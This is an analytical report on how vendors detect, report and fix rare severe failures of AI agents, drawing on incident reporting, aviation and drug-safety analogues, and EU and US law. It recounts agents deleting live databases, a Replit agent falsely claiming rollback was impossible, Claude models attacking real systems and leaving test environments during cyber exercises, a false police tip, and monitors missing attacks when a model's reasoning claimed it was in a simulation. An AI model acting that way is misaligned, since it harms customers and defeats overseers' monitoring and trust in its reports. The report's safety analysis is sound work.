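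Anthropic also tested whether its other monitors would have caught the three incidents from July. The auto mode classifier would have blocked 66% of the actions in the Claude Mythos 5 incident and 55% in the Claude Opus 4.7 incident, but only 7% in an incident involving an unreleased research model. A separate monitor, which reads transcripts after the event, flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions. Two monitors that both read the reasoning could miss the same attack for this reason, so a vendor should vary what its monitors read as well as which models they use.

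### The delay before discovery

A search also has to happen while the records still exist. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes further actions that its models should not have taken. The company says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) dates one of these cases to July 18, when Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a Philadelphia police website a false tip about an unsolved murder while working through practice tasks on randomly selected web pages. The police learned of it from Anthropic on October 7, 81 days later, and found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to officers.

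Anthropic may have discovered the tip before it told the police, so the delay could be shorter than 81 days. The January incident took about seven months to be discovered. If a customer's Claude Code agent had done the same, Anthropic's copy of the transcript and the customer's own could both have been deleted after the usual 30 days, before anyone began to look.

Such delays also make the most recent weeks look safer than they were. A vendor can use the delays in older cases to estimate how many more failures from those weeks will be discovered later. This estimate leaves out failures that nobody ever discovers.

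Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 31, describes a live classifier that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet, so Anthropic no longer has to wait for a log search to find these failures. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending a task after a false alarm does little harm in a test, but stopping a customer's agent halfway through a database update might do more harm than the action that was blocked.

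### Customers' records and privacy

Most of these results come from AI companies' employees or from tests, and customers could use agents quite differently. Employees at an AI company mostly know what an agent can do, and their employer can read their sessions. The cybersecurity tests asked models to break into computer systems and ran without some of the safeguards that customers get. An error rate from either source may not apply to an accountant's agent that reconciles payments. The searches show that staged review is practical across hundreds of millions of transcripts when one company holds them all and is allowed to read them.

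Anthropic has published one comparison of manual approval and auto mode based on customers' sessions. In May and June 2026, it had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, scoring each one for harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a score of at least 7 out of 10, a level that includes deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions.

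Those percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give a disaster rate for all sessions. They could also differ between modes for reasons other than safety. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the percentage with serious harm would fall even if auto mode prevented no harm. Users also choose their mode, and may choose differently for risky work. The comparison supports Anthropic's view that auto mode is at least as safe as typical manual approval, but less strongly than the test with 1,053 testers does.

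Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. False alarms alone could produce that figure. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session in which the classifier checks 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block. Someone would have to read the blocked actions to know how many were dangerous.

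Privacy often prevents that. Anthropic used only sessions from customers who had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis, and those customers may not resemble the rest. Suppose customers who agree make 10% of a vendor's runs, and the vendor finds five severe failures among them. If the other customers have the same failure rate, the total is 50. If their rate is three times as high, perhaps because they connect agents to live databases more often, the total is 140, and if it is a third as high, the total is 20. The vendor can't tell which estimate is closest from the sessions it is allowed to read, and the firms with the most sensitive data are probably among the least willing to share it.

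A vendor might instead run the monitor automatically on everyone's sessions and collect only the number of flags. This protects customers' privacy, but it can't detect a large change in how often a rare failure occurs. If severe failures doubled from 100 to 200, the expected number of flags would rise from 40,083 to about 40,166. A count of that size typically varies by about 200 by chance.

Asking for permission after a session is flagged is more useful, because the vendor can explain which session it wants to read and why. But the customers who answer may differ from those who don't. A firm that has just lost its clients' records might want help urgently, or its lawyers might tell it to share nothing. If a customer's agreement says the vendor keeps no session data, the session may no longer be on the vendor's servers by the time the vendor asks.

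Customers can also run the monitor and review the flags themselves, which avoids sending private records to anyone. If the 10 million calls came from 10,000 customers, each would have about four flags to check, which would take 20 minutes. Customers could also recognise failures that no outsider would, such as the deletion of a volume that held their invoices. But with only 83 real failures among them, more than 99% of customers would find only false alarms, and many would probably stop checking.

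## Pooling incident reports across customers and vendors

Few customers make enough runs to learn about rare, severe failures from their own records alone. A customer with 10,000 runs a year and a severe failure rate of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of a severe failure each year. By the rule of three, that customer would need 300,000 runs without a severe failure, or 30 years' worth, to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. A thousand such customers together make 300,000 runs in about 11 days and can expect 100 severe failures a year.

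In a typical year, about 905 of those customers would have no severe failure, 90 would have one, and five would have more than one. Each of the 90 might reasonably blame bad luck or its own mistake. But if even a tenth of the failures reached a shared database, someone reading those ten reports might notice that four involved the same kind of access token.

### What a useful report contains

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan recommend that incident reports include by default the exact model and product version, settings such as temperature, and the version and abilities of each tool. They would redact private material from the log in the report and have the developer keep the full log for investigators.

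*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to produce a similar list for attacks on agents, much of which also applies to accidents. The list separates what an agent could do from what it did, and the autonomy its designers intended from the autonomy it had during the incident. PocketOS created its token for work on web domains, so a report of only the intended permissions would have left out the permission that mattered. The list also covers whose identity the agent used and what it read from or wrote to its memory.

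For the firm that lost its invoices, a report might look like this:

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | The model and agent product in use on the 3rd |
| Tools and permissions | Could list and delete any of the firm's 40 volumes |
| Sequence of actions | Eight tool calls, with the identifier of each volume |
| Harm | Invoices lost on the 3rd and missed on the 31st |
| Exposure | All runs that month in which the same version could delete storage |

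The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a draft form, has separate boxes for the date of the incident and the date of detection. Analysts can use the two dates to measure how long failures go undetected.

Every participant has to report its exposure, meaning its number of runs, even if it had no failures. In the example of 1,000 customers, about 95 would have at least one severe failure in a year. If only those 95 reported their runs, the database would show 100 failures in 950,000 runs, or one in 9,500, which is more than ten times the true rate. A short monthly report from each customer, with its number of runs with delete rights and its number of failures, would prevent this error.

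Detailed reports can expose the customer. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that standard reports use broad categories instead of free text, with enough reports in each category that nobody can identify a company. That works for common faults, but a rare disaster often depends on an unusual combination of details. In the Supabase case, the important detail was that the agent gave a database tool the wrong address for its scratch copy, which a category such as "database error" would hide. Pustozerova and colleagues also suggest varying the level of detail with the report's purpose, so a restricted version could include details that the public version leaves out.

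### Confidential reporting in aviation

American aviation adopted shared reporting after a crash that an earlier report might have prevented. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had an incident that foreshadowed the crash. They told their employer, but there was no mechanism for telling other airlines (NASA, 2021). That December, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board.

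The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, it received no reports in six months. The airline pilots' union objected to giving the information to the body that could punish them, so NASA, the US space agency, took over as a neutral recipient in 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) works:

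1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker describes an incident or hazard online or by post.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can alert whoever has the authority to fix it, without identifying the reporter.
3. Analysts combine reports of the same event and choose which ones need closer study. They may phone the reporter with questions, and they code the event using standard categories.
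4. Staff return the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, which serves as proof of filing, and remove the identifying details from their own records.
5. The coded record enters a public database, and NASA destroys the original report.

The FAA encourages reporting by waiving fines and licence suspensions for some inadvertent violations. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or cases with evidence that the person is unfit to do the job. The person must have had no violation in the previous five years and must file a report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it. The FAA can still find that a violation occurred, and AOPA's *NASA ASRS reports* warns that the finding stays on the pilot's record.

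The system received 106,087 reports in 2023 and more than 2 million from 1976 through 2023. Over that longer period, it sent 7,436 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. In one 2023 case, pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for circling near the same radio beacon. After an alert, the FAA confirmed the discrepancy and arranged to correct the charts, without anyone having to estimate how often it had confused a pilot.

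The most useful lesson for agents is that a single report can be enough to justify an alert. If one report showed that a hosting platform stores backups inside the volume they protect, a neutral body could alert the platform and its customers. NASA cannot order a correction, however, so its reporting system depends on others to cooperate.

Aviation's incident reporting system can't measure how safe flying is. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against statistical claims based only on the number of reports, because people choose whether to file them. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. Fewer flights meant fewer incidents to report, so the drop isn't evidence that flying became safer. Aviation at least has separate records of flights and hours flown to compare with its accident counts.

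### Drug reactions and disproportionate reports

Drug regulators have a similar problem. Trials with a few thousand patients often miss a reaction that affects one patient in 50,000, so regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration also collect reports after a drug goes on sale. The process has four main steps:

1. Doctors and patients report reactions that they suspect a drug caused, and manufacturers have to pass on serious cases they learn about.
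2. Staff code the reactions with standard medical terms and look for duplicates.
3. A program searches for drugs and reactions that appear together unusually often.
4. Reviewers read the individual reports and look for other evidence, such as patient records, before deciding whether to change the drug's warnings or restrict its use.

A common measure for the search is the *reporting odds ratio*. Suppose a database holds 100,000 reports, and 1,000 of them concern a new drug.

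| | Liver failure | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 980 |
| All other drugs | 495 | 98,505 |

The ratio compares the odds that a report mentions liver failure for the new drug with the same odds for all other drugs:

(20 ÷ 980) ÷ (495 ÷ 98,505) = 4.1

To get a 95% interval, the analyst divides and multiplies this result by

e^(1.96 × √(1/20 + 1/980 + 1/495 + 1/98,505)) = 1.57

The interval is 2.6 to 6.4. Analysts often investigate a pair if the bottom of its interval is above 1 and it has at least three reports, so this pair would qualify.

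Reviewers use the ratio to decide which reports to read first. It doesn't show that the drug makes liver failure four times as likely, because the database doesn't count the people who took the drug without trouble. Doctors also fail to report most reactions, and they report more of them when a drug is new or in the news. Patients who take the drug may already have had a higher risk of liver disease.

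### What would have to change for agents

The same search could cover pairs of a tool and a failure, such as a particular database tool and the loss of live data. Comparisons between vendors would be less reliable. Suppose the new drug in the table were an agent, and the 20 cases were deletions of live data. If the vendor fixed half of the agent's minor faults, the other reports might fall from 980 to 490. The ratio would double to 8.1, even though the agent deleted as much data as before. The search would also miss a danger that every agent shared equally, because it would produce no unusual ratio.

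A count of exposed runs would solve both problems. Agent vendors are in some ways better placed to measure exposure than drug companies, which know how many pills they sold but not how many people took them. A vendor can count its product's runs by version, though hosting platforms would have to supply the number of runs that had delete rights.

Agents also change much faster than drugs, which can keep the same ingredients for decades. A vendor may replace an agent's model within weeks. In the group of 1,000 customers, a version that lasted six weeks would cause about 12 severe failures. If customers reported one in ten, the database would probably receive one or two reports, fewer than the usual minimum of three for a pair. Some reports would arrive after the vendor had withdrawn the version.

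Analysts need to group reports by what stays the same between model versions, such as the tool, the permission or the hosting platform. A token that can delete backups is dangerous with almost any model. Each report should still record the model version, so analysts can check whether an update made the failure more common.

NASA's practice of destroying original reports would also need to change. A pilot's account is still useful without the pilot's name, but engineers who want to replay an agent's failure need its instructions, files and tool responses, which may be full of names and passwords. A neutral body could store this evidence separately and limit who can read it. That would protect reporters less than destroying the evidence, and some customers would probably refuse to take part.

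Companies also have to keep the evidence until somebody asks for it. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, much longer than Anthropic's usual 30 days. They warn that even six months may be too short if an attacker gradually corrupts an agent's memory. They also warn that an attacker might cause an incident just to force the victim to disclose confidential information in its report.

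### Who gains from reporting

A vendor that learns about a fault can fix it before more customers leave, and a record of honest disclosure may win it business. But competitors share the benefits of a public report, because they can fix the same fault without admitting that they had it, while the vendor that reported it takes the damage to its reputation. If two vendors each have ten severe failures and only one publishes all of them, that vendor looks more dangerous. Ezell and colleagues conclude that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings outside the company.

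Customers have their own reasons not to report incidents. A firm that loses its clients' bookings may not want them to know that it gave an agent access to live data. It may also believe that it caused the loss by storing a token with too many permissions or failing to test its backups. Often this is partly true, so complaining to the vendor feels pointless and complaining publicly is embarrassing.

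Confidential reporting would protect companies from embarrassment more than from liability. The FAA can promise not to fine a pilot because the FAA would have imposed the fine, but no AI regulator can promise that a client won't sue over lost records. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend the European Union's aviation rules as a model because they combine compulsory and voluntary reporting, protect reporters from punishment, and remove identifying details. Those rules show that reporters can be protected even when reporting is compulsory, but a company may still worry about claims from its customers.

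Software contracts commonly limit the vendor's liability to what the customer paid over the previous year. A customer who pays $200 a month and loses $250,000 could recover at most $2,400. This cap gives the vendor less reason to study large losses, but it also reduces how much the vendor could owe after admitting a failure.

Insurance may not cover the remaining losses. Standard US general liability policies don't treat electronic data as tangible property, so they usually don't cover a wiped database. Cyber policies may pay to restore data, but some cover only attacks, which would leave out damage by an agent using its owner's credentials. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

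Insurers could become good collectors of incident reports. They see losses from many customers, know how many policies they have sold, and can require agent logs before paying a claim. They would miss uninsured losses and those too small to claim. There is also little public evidence that they already ask customers for agent logs or the number of times their agents ran.

### Whether the law requires a report

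Several laws now require AI companies to report serious incidents, but most of them would not require a report if an AI agent wiped a company's database. The table shows the law as of December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Would the vendor have to report a wiped database? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Little practical effect before December 2027 | Usually not |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Possibly |
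| California's SB 53 | In force | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No |

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. It formally began to apply on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Like the logging requirement, those rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Until then, the reporting duty appears to cover almost no systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), listed systems already on the market by December 2027 will be exempt unless they are substantially modified later. Agents change often, so many may lose that exemption.

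Even after 2027, a general programming agent like the one at PocketOS would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that ranked job applicants would. If the ranking agent wiped the employer's records, the vendor would have to decide whether the loss met the definition of a serious incident. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* lists the qualifying harms as death, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. The act doesn't specify whether data is property. A near miss would not qualify, because the duty to report depends on harm.

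Article 72 could eventually provide the missing exposure figures. It requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a written plan for monitoring how their products perform after sale. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these plans. If the template included the number of runs with each type of permission, regulators could calculate failure rates as well as read about individual failures.

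Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, whatever customers use them for. Their providers must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has said a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Of the four duties, this one is the most likely to cover a wiped database, but only if the loss counts as serious harm to property and the provider hears about it. The provider might not, because many customers would complain to the company that sold them the agent, which may not have made the model.

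California's law sets a much higher threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The term includes harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A $250,000 loss falls far below that threshold, and losses from separate incidents cannot be added together to reach it. Other categories cover stolen models and loss of control, but only if somebody is hurt or killed.

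The law also covers deception that injures no one, but only when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Replit's agent wrongly telling its user that a rollback was impossible would not qualify either.

New York's law, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), uses the same definitions but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, counted from when they determine that it happened or have good reason to believe it did. Developers still don't have to report a database loss that falls below the threshold.

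Both states will exempt individual reports from public records requests and publish anonymous summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. A customer choosing an agent would therefore learn little from the summaries, even about the incidents they cover. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences reports to California's emergency services office will have.

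Older laws that don't concern AI are more likely to apply. Under the EU's data protection law, the accidental destruction of personal data is a breach, and the company responsible for the data must notify the regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Banks and other financial firms must also report major computer incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, as A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains. Customers file these reports with different authorities. A data protection report must describe the affected records and people, but it doesn't have to include the agent's version or permissions, so the vendor may learn nothing from it.

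### Voluntary incident databases

Anyone can search the voluntary databases, which cover incidents that the reporting laws leave out. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor take most of their cases from news articles, while the AI Vulnerability Database collects weaknesses that people submit. MITRE, a US non-profit, also runs a scheme for sharing AI incident reports. These sources preserve cases that might otherwise be lost, including some that companies would rather not publicize, and give researchers a shared set of examples.

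Established incident databases usually contain too little detail to explain an agent's failure. Ezell and colleagues found that these databases lack the activity logs, system details and tool information that investigators need. They give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract private data. Public notices described the attack but not how Copilot processed the email, so outsiders could not tell exactly why the attack worked or whether the fix was sufficient.

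Broad categories cause a similar problem. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after a misread stop sign. An incident database could list both as collisions with similar injuries, even though engineers would have to fix different faults. It could also group the PocketOS and Supabase cases as deleted databases. PocketOS needed backups stored elsewhere and a token with fewer rights, while the Supabase developer needed a check that the scratch database was not the live one.

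## Correcting a rare failure and checking the correction

A detailed report of one severe failure is usually enough to prevent an exact repeat. It is harder to prevent the same kind of failure on another disk, through another command, or after the next model update. Showing that a fix worked is also hard when the failure happens only once in 100,000 runs.

### From one failure to a repair

The firm that lost its invoices could go about it in this order:

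1. Contain the harm. The firm suspends the agent's delete rights, asks the cloud provider whether it can still recover the volume, and saves the transcript before the copies expire.
2. Rebuild the sequence of actions. An engineer compares the agent's log with the provider's and finds that the agent checked only whether a running machine was using each volume on the 3rd.
3. Find the class of failure. The instance is one deleted volume of invoices. The class is any deletion that depends on whether something is in use at that moment, which would also cover a database that only the yearly audit opens.
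4. Choose a repair. The agent could check a full year of use before deleting anything, or the provider could keep deleted volumes for 60 days.
5. Test the repair. The engineer rebuilds the account as it stood on the 3rd, on an isolated copy, and runs the agent many times, with other rarely used volumes as well as the invoices.
6. Watch for the failure's return. The firm repeats the test whenever the vendor changes the model, and counts near misses in between.

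The right repair depends on why the agent failed. An Alignment Forum post, *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, points out that a model that deliberately broke a rule would evade a simple text filter, so its developer would need a stronger and more expensive repair than for an honest mistake.

Engineers can look for the cause of a failure by restarting the agent partway through the run and changing one piece of evidence at a time. Anthropic did this after its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the exercise's fictional target. When Anthropic replayed the key moments, the model engaged with the company's systems about 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed the business was years old made almost no difference (67%). A notice that access was not permitted cut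 the figure to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data and changed nothing. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. The model had already recognised the company as real but assumed it had permission, so training it to recognise real companies would have been the wrong fix.

Claude Mythos 5, which caused a different incident, mostly continued until there was unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. A repair that corrects one model may therefore do little for another.

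### Preventing the act or limiting the damage

Training, instructions and classifiers make a harmful act rarer. Instructions are the quickest to change, and their wording matters. Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If the claim is false, the agent has no rule against using the internet. Similarly, the instruction "do not delete anything used in the past year" would still protect the invoices if someone had wrongly listed their volume as unused.

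Training can change an agent's behaviour across many tasks, but it may make the agent less pleasant to use. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained on early versions of tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting that they were impossible. The second was trained without these tasks and was also penalised for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic chose the second version because employees found it much more usable and tests showed only a small difference in behaviour. The company now considers this choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor conduct. The users were Anthropic's own staff, but the case is direct evidence that user preference can lead a developer to reject training meant to correct a failure.

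Other repairs limit the harm from bad actions the agent will still sometimes take. How well each one works depends on the failure, as the invoice case shows.

| Repair | Effect on the lost invoices |
|---|---|
| Separate test and live systems | None, because the cleanup had to happen on the live account |
| Narrow permissions | The agent could have proposed the six deletions but not carried them out |
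| Deletion delayed by 48 hours | None, because the firm noticed after 28 days |
| Backups the agent cannot reach | Full recovery, if the firm kept them for more than 28 days |

These repairs work whatever the agent's reason for acting, and they keep working when the model changes. Engineers can also test them like ordinary software, by sending a delete request and seeing what happens.

### What Replit and Railway changed

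Replit responded within days of the deletion of Jason Lemkin's live database. On July 20, 2025, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had begun separating test databases from live ones over the weekend. According to NDTV, he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Fortune (2025) adds that Replit improved its rollback system and was introducing a planning-only mode that lets users talk to the agent without risking live code. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the separated databases as a beta release.

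Lemkin's company, SaaStr, judged that these changes addressed most of its problems. SaaStr attributes the agent's false claim about rollbacks partly to the agent not having access to Replit's documentation, which Replit then provided. But SaaStr still could not enforce a freeze on changes. It had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, to stop, and a planning mode protects only users who switch it on.

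Replit's agent can no longer directly modify the live databases that Replit manages. Replit's documentation says that, for most apps, the agent can access live data only through a read-only copy. The agent can still affect live data indirectly, because if it changes the structure of the test database, Replit makes the same changes to the live one when the customer publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the customer try them on a copy and waits for approval, but a customer who doesn't confirm that a column was renamed will lose the data in it. Some older apps also shared one database with their copies until Replit shut those databases down on June 8, 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

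The PocketOS deletion happened on April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the hosting platform's account of what it changed that week. Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but deletions requested through its API, which programs and agents use, took effect at once. Railway extended the delay to the API and to the backups. The token had access to the whole account even though Railway offered narrower ones, and the company promised only to make the choice clearer.

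Railway had therefore protected users only when they clicked a button, not when their agents sent a request. Abdelwahab writes that the issue can't happen again, which is fair if somebody notices the deletion within two days.

Customers have also complained about Railway's own built-in agent. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo reported that the agent deleted a disk with backups of a live database after being asked to analyse a connection error. The public thread ends without an explanation. It could have been a false alarm, because when danniel-porto made a very similar complaint in May, in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, Railway's support bot replied that the deletion had only been staged for review and then discarded.

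Public complaints led to fast repairs at Replit and Railway, which supports the argument from commercial feedback. But Lemkin and PocketOS's founder both drew wide attention online, while most customers can only open a support thread.

After the PocketOS deletion, too, the repairs came from the company that stored the data, Railway, and not from the agent's suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* noted at the time that Cursor and Anthropic had made no similar announcements. Delaying deletions at Railway does not protect customers of other platforms or files on a developer's own computer. In July 2026, the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* recorded reports from several developers that another vendor's model had deleted their data without permission.

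### Replaying the failure

A failure that is very rare across all runs can be common from one starting point, and a tester who recreates that starting point needs few runs to check a correction. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. If a repaired model completed 13 runs of the same test without such an action, the tester could rule out an unchanged rate of 21% with 95% confidence. The original rate could have been as low as 10%, in which case the tester would need 29 clean runs. The model had internet access by design in these tests, so any repeat should use a copy of the test environment that is sealed off from the internet.

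After its own incidents, Anthropic built a simulated cybersecurity exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Another AI model, acting as an automated auditor, simulated the environment and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into somebody else's system. Out of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took such an action in 82%. The rate was 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. About 15 runs of each model would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 82% and 31%, while directly comparing rates of rare disasters in production can take millions of runs.

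The result is an improvement on Mythos 5 but doesn't show steady progress, because the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21% and 22%. Anthropic cautions against ranking the models precisely, since the scores depend on details of the auditor.

These percentages don't measure how often disasters happen in deployment, because the auditor was trying to cause failures and Anthropic doesn't know how often customers' agents meet an impossible task with unclear limits. The ratio between two models is more useful because it doesn't depend on how rare the situation is. If the recreation is faithful, replacing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 removes about 60% of the severe actions that arise in this kind of situation.

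It is hard to tell whether the recreation is faithful. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly expressed the belief that at least part of its surroundings was fake. Some models might behave better in a real situation, while others might behave worse because they recognise tests and act more carefully during them. METR (2026) warned that Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested may have weakened the results of Anthropic's earlier assessment of it. The recreation could therefore overstate or understate how badly a model would behave in a real situation, and the error could differ between the old model and the repaired one.

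A database deletion is easier to recreate convincingly than a failure that involves the open internet. Engineers can restore the real files to an isolated server with the same permissions and instructions. They don't need to invent people or websites, and the agent's tool calls change a real copy of the files, which a program can check for damage.

Replays can also mislead when they cover too few situations. Anthropic restarted several models just before the harmful actions in three of its incidents and recorded whether they went ahead on the next turn. Opus 5 held back every time when restarted from the Mythos 5 transcript, but almost never when restarted from the transcript of an unreleased research model. Replaying only the Mythos 5 incident would have made the failure look fixed in Opus 5.

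The same experiments showed that what looks like good judgement in a single run can be largely luck. The research model had stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, but when Anthropic restarted it from that point, it stopped in only about 5% of attempts.

Anthropic has added these scenarios to its standard pre-release tests. It acknowledges that its earlier tests did not anticipate the incidents and that other gaps probably remain. A vendor can avoid fitting a repair to the last incident by developing it on some variants of the failure and testing it on the others. For the Supabase deletion, engineers might develop a check with one database tool and test it with tools its author had never seen. This method still does not test for failures that nobody has imagined.

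### Counting near misses

Near misses are useful because they are more common than disasters. Suppose one run in 1,000 includes an attempt to destroy live data, and safeguards stop all but one in 100 of those attempts. The disaster rate is then one in 100,000. To confirm that a repair had halved that rate, the vendor would need about 3.6 million runs before the repair and as many after. Attempts are 100 times as common, so the vendor could confirm that they had halved with about 36,000 runs in each period. It would expect 36 attempts before the repair and 18 after.

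A halving of attempts means a halving of disasters only if the safeguards still stop the same share:

disaster rate = attempt rate × share of attempts that get through

A repair can change the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. Suppose a million runs include 1,000 attempts. The safeguards stop 990, which all use an ordinary delete command, and miss ten that use a database reset. The vendor trains the agent on the 990 blocked attempts, which halves the number of attempts that use the delete command but doesn't affect those that use the reset. A million runs now include 495 blocked attempts and still ten that get through, so the share has risen from 1% to about 2%.

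That change is hard to detect in production data. To distinguish 2% from 1% with the same confidence, the vendor needs about 1,800 attempts from each period. After the repair, an attempt occurs about once in 2,000 runs, so the post-repair sample again requires 3.6 million runs, which eliminates the saving.

The vendor can instead test the safeguards directly by sending 1,800 destructive commands of many kinds to a copy of the system and counting how many succeed. In the invented case, a test that included resets would reveal the gap in the safeguards on the first day. At PocketOS, deleting a copied volume through the API would have shown that the 48-hour delay didn't apply and that the backups disappeared from view along with the volume. The overall share of commands that succeed can be misleading if the test uses a different mix of commands from the one agents really send, so the vendor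 should report the results separately for each kind.

Anthropic's simulations offer some evidence that milder and more serious misbehaviour can change separately. In a second scenario, with software and data tasks, Anthropic measured how often models tried to get past the limits of their test environment.

| Model | Tried to leave the test environment | Took a severely harmful action in the cybersecurity exercise |
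|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0% | 33% |

The other column contradicts two conclusions drawn from attempts to leave: that Mythos 5.1 had solved the problem and that Sonnet 4.6 was the most dangerous of the four. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of blocked and completed deletions would be, because the two columns come from different tasks. It still suggests that a vendor should choose near misses that differ from the disaster only in whether a safeguard worked, instead of counting any sign of disobedience.

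The count of near misses also depends on how hard the vendor looks for them. In October, Anthropic reported several kinds of low-harm action, including Claude submitting sensitive forms on real websites, as part of an effort to publish such findings more often. A policy like that will produce more reports even if the models stay the same. To compare near misses before and after a repair, a vendor has to run the same monitor over both periods.

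### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company corrected a model's behavior, from the first warning to renewed use. OpenAI had given some of its staff access to the model, which was designed to work alone for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed, and the company paused access.

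OpenAI then turned the observed failures into new tests. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember instructions kept their behaviour acceptable for longer. It also built a monitor that reads the whole run, because a series of actions can be harmful even when each one looks acceptable. The monitor can pause the run for the user to review.

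Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

This is good evidence that limited use can reveal faults that tests miss, and that a company can act on them before customers encounter them. It is weaker evidence that the repair worked. OpenAI gives neither the number of replays nor the number of runs since the repair, so nobody outside the company can calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. It also notes that the replays were imperfect reconstructions in which the model might not repeat the action.

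The severity grades are also open to question. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on the machine, but the command timed out. No harm followed, so "low severity" describes the outcome. If the machine had been running a customer's live service, the same command could have been a near miss, with harm avoided only by luck.

OpenAI has kept adjusting the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Each adjustment could let more harmful actions through, so the company would need to rerun the replays after each one.

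### Who judges the repair

OpenAI and Anthropic both designed their own repairs, chose the tests and graded the results. Each has a commercial reason to resume work and to conclude that its repair succeeded. They also have the transcripts, the models and the staff who understand them, which outsiders usually lack.

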